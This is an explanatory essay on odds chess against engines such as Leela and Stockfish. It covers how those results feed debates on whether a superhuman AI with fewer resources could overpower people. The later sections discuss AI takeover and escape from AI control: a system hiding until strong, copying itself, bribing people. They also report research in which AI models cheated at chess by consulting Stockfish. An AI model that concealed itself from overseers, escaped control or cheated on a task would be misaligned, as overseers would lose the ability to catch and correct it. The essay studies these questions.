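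Humans had to play very accurately to win. Otherwise their rook advantage tended to shrink gradually until one serious mistake brought the game close to a draw, and later mistakes lost it. After the event, Kaufman estimated that at classical time limits a human needs a rating of about 2400 to play Leela on even terms with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight. He added 100 points for somewhat faster games.

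Ehlvest also came back to odds chess. At 63, still rated 2532, he played Leela four three-minute games at queen odds, winning one and losing three. No game was decided by a player running out of time, and he moved faster than he needed to. Rybka had beaten him by a similar margin at pawn odds in 2007, when he had 45 minutes for each game.

More results are available for a smaller handicap, in which Leela gives up its queen and the opponent gives up a knight. Kaufman evaluates this starting position at 5.21 pawns, about two thirds of his figure for a whole queen. In early 2026 he offered $300 to the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), most players began at three minutes a game with no added time, and Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games.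 Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move.

International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the new limit. Leela's performance corresponded to an international blitz rating of about 2580, over 100 points lower than without the extra second. Results by opponent were very uneven:

- Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 in blitz, won 20–14 after a losing first day.
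- Felix Xie, an international master, lost 32–25.
- Two other international masters scored around 30%, and nobody else came close to that.

Xiong said that earlier one-minute games against the queen-odds bots had helped him a lot. A win against Leela took more than 70 moves on average, which is why one second per move mattered so much. Leela often steered toward closed positions that the opponent could not open without giving back material. The prize rules probably helped Leela too. Players could draw fairly easily by repeating moves while Leela was still far behind, but a draw would not win them the $300, so they had a reason to keep taking risks.

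The queen-for-knight bot used a network trained for rook odds because it had none of its own. On 21 March 2026 Kaufman opened another challenge in which Leela starts without both knights. He evaluates this handicap as slightly larger (5.64 pawns), but Leela has a network trained specifically for it. In earlier games the two-knight bot had done almost as well against humans as the queen-for-knight bot. But the international master Kacper Drozdowski had beaten it convincingly at 3'+1", so Kaufman started the new challenge without the extra second per move.

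## How odds results are used in arguments about superintelligence

Writers on AI risk ask whether an AI system that is far more skilled than people, but starts with far fewer resources, could take power while humans still control the armies, power stations and data centres. They are drawn to chess because both factors can be measured there, skill in Elo points and resources in pawns.

Rybka's match against Ehlvest hardly features in arguments about superintelligence. The main texts rely on AlphaZero, Stockfish, Komodo and Leela, and their closest link to the 2007 match is that some of them use Kaufman's estimates of what a pawn or a knight is worth. They also tend not to distinguish three claims: that skill can make up for some missing material, that there is a limit to how much, and that the limit in chess is informative about the limit in a real conflict. The 2007 result is evidence that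 skill can make up for roughly a pawn. Finding the limit requires games at much larger odds, and applying it outside chess requires an argument that the two kinds of contest are alike, which no chess result can provide.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares the best engine's rating in 2024, 3643, with Carlsen's peak of 2882 and derives an expected win rate of 98.8% for the engine. This is good evidence of superhuman skill in games that start with equal material, even though engine and human ratings come from separate pools of players. It gives no information about how well the engine would do if it started with less material than its opponent.

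### The price of a queen in Elo points

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders tried to answer the question with a short calculation in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023). An excerpt appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* The calculation has four steps:

1. AlphaZero, the program that DeepMind revealed in 2017 and that learned chess by playing itself, is rated around 3500.
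2. A pawn is worth about 200 Elo points, according to Kaufman.
3. Without its queen, AlphaZero should therefore play like someone rated about 1500.
4. A grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably crush such a player.

The excerpt concludes that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". It predicts that AlphaZero would win 100 games against all the world's grandmasters combined before they won one. But AlphaZero mostly plays openings that humans have used for centuries, and it lost 24 of 1,200 games to Stockfish. The excerpt predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will likewise do what people already do, only better, and under the same physical laws.

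The third step counts a queen as ten pawns. The value of nine taught to beginners would give AlphaZero a rating of 1700, and Kaufman's opening value of eight would give it 1900. The choice hardly matters, because the grandmaster should score at least 97% with any of these values.

Multiplying a single Elo value per pawn by ten is a bigger problem, because that value changes with the players and the size of the handicap. His 2024 estimates for Carlsen are about 330 Elo points per pawn of evaluation at pawn-and-move odds and about 250 at knight odds. For a 1600 player giving knight odds, the estimate is only about 90.

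Leela offers a fairly direct test, because its developers followed AlphaZero's published method. If each pawn is worth 200 rating points, a 3500-rated engine playing without a rook should perform at between 2500 and 2700. Leela Chess Zero gives results for 59 blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50, with most games played at three minutes plus two seconds a move. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909, compared with 2321 in the classical games in Jerusalem. The calculation doesn't account for the time limit, which changed the result by nearly 600 points.

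A handicap doesn't turn an engine into a player with one fixed lower rating, because its results also depend on the opponent. Leela's performance rating in Jerusalem rose to 2417 when Kaufman counted only games against titled players. Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept these draws, while stronger ones play on.

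The prediction of 1500 for queen odds is far too low for fast games. Kaufman reported in late 2025 that a human needed to be nearly as strong as an international master, or rated about 2400, to break even in blitz. A 2500 grandmaster would be a modest favourite on those terms, although Ehlvest, who was rated about 2500, lost three games out of four.

But the prediction may not be far off for slow games. In five classical games that Leela started without two knights, a smaller handicap than a queen, its performance rating was only 1743. Three opponents were juniors whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength, and Kaufman suspected that Leela's rating against established adults was closer to 2000. Even so, a grandmaster with two hours and an extra queen should beat Leela easily. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were probably right about who would win at that speed, though their method would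 have given the wrong answer for blitz.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested the idea by playing Stockfish 14 with some of its pieces removed. He put his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549, a gap at which the Elo formula gives him one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. He set up the positions in Lichess's board editor and played against the strongest setting, which thinks for a second per move.

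| Odds | Result | Beginner's value in pawns | Kaufman's opening value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | He lost 1 of 10 games | 9 | 8 |
| Two bishops | He won about half | 6 | 7 |
| Rook | About 20 games before his first draw, 30 more before his first win | 5 | 4 |
| Knight | He lost every game | 3 | 3 |

The large difference between two-bishop odds and rook odds surprised titotal, because the beginner's scale puts them only one point apart. Kaufman's opening values put them three points apart, which fits the results much better. titotal's explanation was that the extra rook starts stuck in the corner, so he was in effect playing the opening with equal material. By the time he could use the rook, Stockfish had usually won back most of its value.

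At queen odds, he tried to avoid serious blunders and exchange pieces whenever he could. On the beginner's scale, he started with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, an advantage of 30%. If both sides lose all their knights and bishops, the totals become 27 and 18, an advantage of 50%. Exchanges also leave Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity's position against an AGI to that of an amateur against a grandmaster, and argued that the details don't matter because the amateur can't expect to win. titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen. If people discovered a rogue AI early, its advantage in intelligence might face a huge human advantage in resources. He thought there would always be some imbalance that no intelligence could overcome. He added that a less intelligent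 AI under human control might defeat a much more intelligent rogue one if it had enough resources behind it.

He claimed only that the victory of brains over brawn isn't "obvious". One clear case in which a vastly more skilled player loses for lack of material would be enough to support that.

### What Stockfish's defeat leaves out

titotal's score at queen odds was suspiciously good. If a queen costs 2,000 points, Stockfish should have played like someone rated about 1550, and an 1100 player should have scored about 7%. He scored about 90%. The calculation that made Leela too weak in blitz makes Stockfish far too strong. The discrepancy grows if handicaps count for less among weaker players, a point for which titotal himself quoted Kaufman.

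The most likely explanation is that Stockfish plays badly when it starts without its queen. nem, a player rated 1300, also beat it at queen odds, as described in *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* nem still expected to lose to Carlsen at the same odds, although Carlsen is much weaker than Stockfish in normal chess. nem compares Carlsen without a queen to a footballer with his legs tied who hops around and still scores, and Stockfish to one who falls over and tries to play his usual game. nem guessed that an engine trained to play with less material would win.

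A Lichess article, *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, compares an ordinary engine, which chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply, to a rock-paper-scissors player who picks each option with equal probability. Such a player can't be exploited, but on average wins only as often as they lose, even against someone who always plays rock.

A player in the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* called full-strength Stockfish "quite easy to beat" at queen odds but found Leela's odds-trained network a completely different opponent. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura had played Leela at three handicaps by July 2025. Nakamura drew a match of very fast games at queen odds and lost blitz matches by 14–2 at knight odds and 9½–4½ at rook odds. He had expected going from knight odds to rook odds to help him more.

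These results undermine titotal's main example. He had argued that anyone who thinks superior intelligence always wins must also expect Stockfish to beat him at queen odds, and Stockfish did not. An engine trained to play at queen odds very probably would beat him. His games set a lower bound on how well a superhuman player can do without a queen, and these results show that the bound was very low.

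Odds results don't show that engines can now overcome any handicap. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (Gillen, 2025) sorts games between Leela and Lichess users at larger handicaps, up to a queen and both rooks, by the human's rating and the time limit. One commenter, who had only ever played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, faced Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter won after nine games and a stalemate. The whole series took about 40 minutes.

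That commenter attributed the win to how few options Leela had left. Superhuman search is much more useful when there are many moves to consider. After enough exchanges, Leela had so few possible moves that a near-beginner could check each one for danger. This is titotal's strategy, and it still works against an engine trained for odds if the initial advantage is large enough to survive the player's mistakes. The commenter expected to lose if Leela kept two more pieces.

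Gillen thought the data overstated Leela's strength because people who start winning consistently tend to stop or move to harder odds, while people who lose keep trying. Many also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than they would against a human. A commenter with a Lichess blitz rating of about 2470 needed about 70 games at queen odds, with five minutes plus three seconds per move, to get above 50%, which suggests that practice also matters. But Gillen expected moderate further improvement if Leela searched more deeply or studied each opponent's past games. Any limit estimated from these games is therefore provisional, and errors in both directions are likely.

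Another figure in Leela's favour may overstate how well a human must play to beat it. At rook odds in Jerusalem, nobody won with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, which the Leela Chess Zero project describes as near-perfection. But the player in the forum thread on queen odds noticed that computer analysis often gave him 99% in games he had won with obviously poor moves, which he had chosen to force exchanges. When a player is far enough ahead, such moves barely change the likely result, so they barely lower his accuracy score.

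Searching for an engine's blind spots is less promising. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but can't make progress. People can easily see it is a draw, yet Stockfish scores it as winning for White. Stockfish still beats every human, and the post cites Komodo's win over Nakamura at two-pawn odds to show how strong engines are. It argues that an AI could likewise win a struggle for control of the future without being better than people at everything.

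Kaufman drew a similar lesson about persistence from the queen-for-knight challenge, writing for Leela Chess Zero in March 2026 that Leela had shown how many obstacles a player can create from a position most people would resign. He was also sure that Leela's results would get noticeably worse with every minute added to the clock. The same games therefore supported both the view that skill can overcome a surprisingly large material deficit and the view that a careful opponent with enough time can prevent this.

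### Whether a limit in chess applies elsewhere

titotal named many of the weaknesses of his analogy himself. In chess, both players see the whole board and follow the same rules, and neither can acquire new pieces except by promoting a pawn. The world outside has secret information, new technology and betrayal, all of which he thought would favour the more intelligent side. Human generals have also won battles while badly outnumbered. He concluded that the equivalent of an extra queen in a war with an AGI would have to be far more than 30% more people.

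An AI system also doesn't have to follow the rules. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) describes research in which AI models played against Stockfish and some, including OpenAI's o1-preview, cheated by getting help from Stockfish itself.

The players in an odds game also know they have an opponent, and they agree on the handicap beforehand. titotal's scenario depends on people catching the AI early, while it still relies on them for electricity and servers. Commenters under his post objected that catching it is also a contest of intelligence, since a capable system would avoid revealing itself at its weakest. If they are right, the AI has some choice over when the conflict starts and how large its handicap is by then.

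nem ends with a list of things that would decide the real contest. It includes whether people are organised and have practised, whether the AI can copy itself, whether it has bribed anyone on the human side, and whether it can remove its handicap. None of these has much of a counterpart in chess, where a bishop can't change sides. titotal's rook, though, does suggest a problem of organisation. An army that nobody can deploy in time is worth about as much as a rook in the corner, however large it looks in a count of resources.

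Some of the differences between odds chess and a conflict with an AI favour the humans. Having all the world's militaries against a system confined to a few data centres is a much bigger advantage than an extra queen. titotal remarked that it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your servers at 800 km/h. Leela has also had conditions that a rogue AI might not get. Its odds versions had played over a million games by December 2025, and losing had no consequences for them. Their developers could study the results and adjust the openings, networks and search.

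Gillen makes a related comparison with AI control, the attempt to get useful work safely from AI systems that might try to escape. Gillen quotes a passage from the case for control that lists the handicaps such a system would have. It might have less time to reason unobserved, it would know less about the countermeasures, and it would have little chance to practise against them. A failed escape would probably leave it in a much worse position. These handicaps are in information and practice, whereas Leela lacks only material.

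A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum excerpt suggested comparing several games, starting with tic-tac-toe, where a person who moves first can draw against a perfect player, and then moving on to chess and Go. The richer the choice of strategies, the more an advantage in skill should be worth, and the real world is much richer than Go. A commenter under titotal's post added that computer opponents in strategy video games often get extra resources at high difficulty levels, yet good human players still beat them. Both examples suggest that skill can overcome larger disadvantages outside chess, but they don't show how much larger, and the video games show only that skilled people can beat rather poor programs.

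Gillen recommends games against Leela to people who feel sure that structural advantages outweigh intelligence, but doubts that the games can settle the dispute over control. Gillen mostly agrees with control's supporters about how likely a near-human-level AI is to escape, but disagrees with them about the plan to have such systems solve the alignment problem while people contain them. People would need enormous effort, Gillen expects, to tell good research from research that an AI had learned to make look good. When the work failed, Gillen expects, developers would keep training more capable systems and giving them more tools, even as escape became more likely. This would shrink the human advantage that the missing pieces represent in odds chess.
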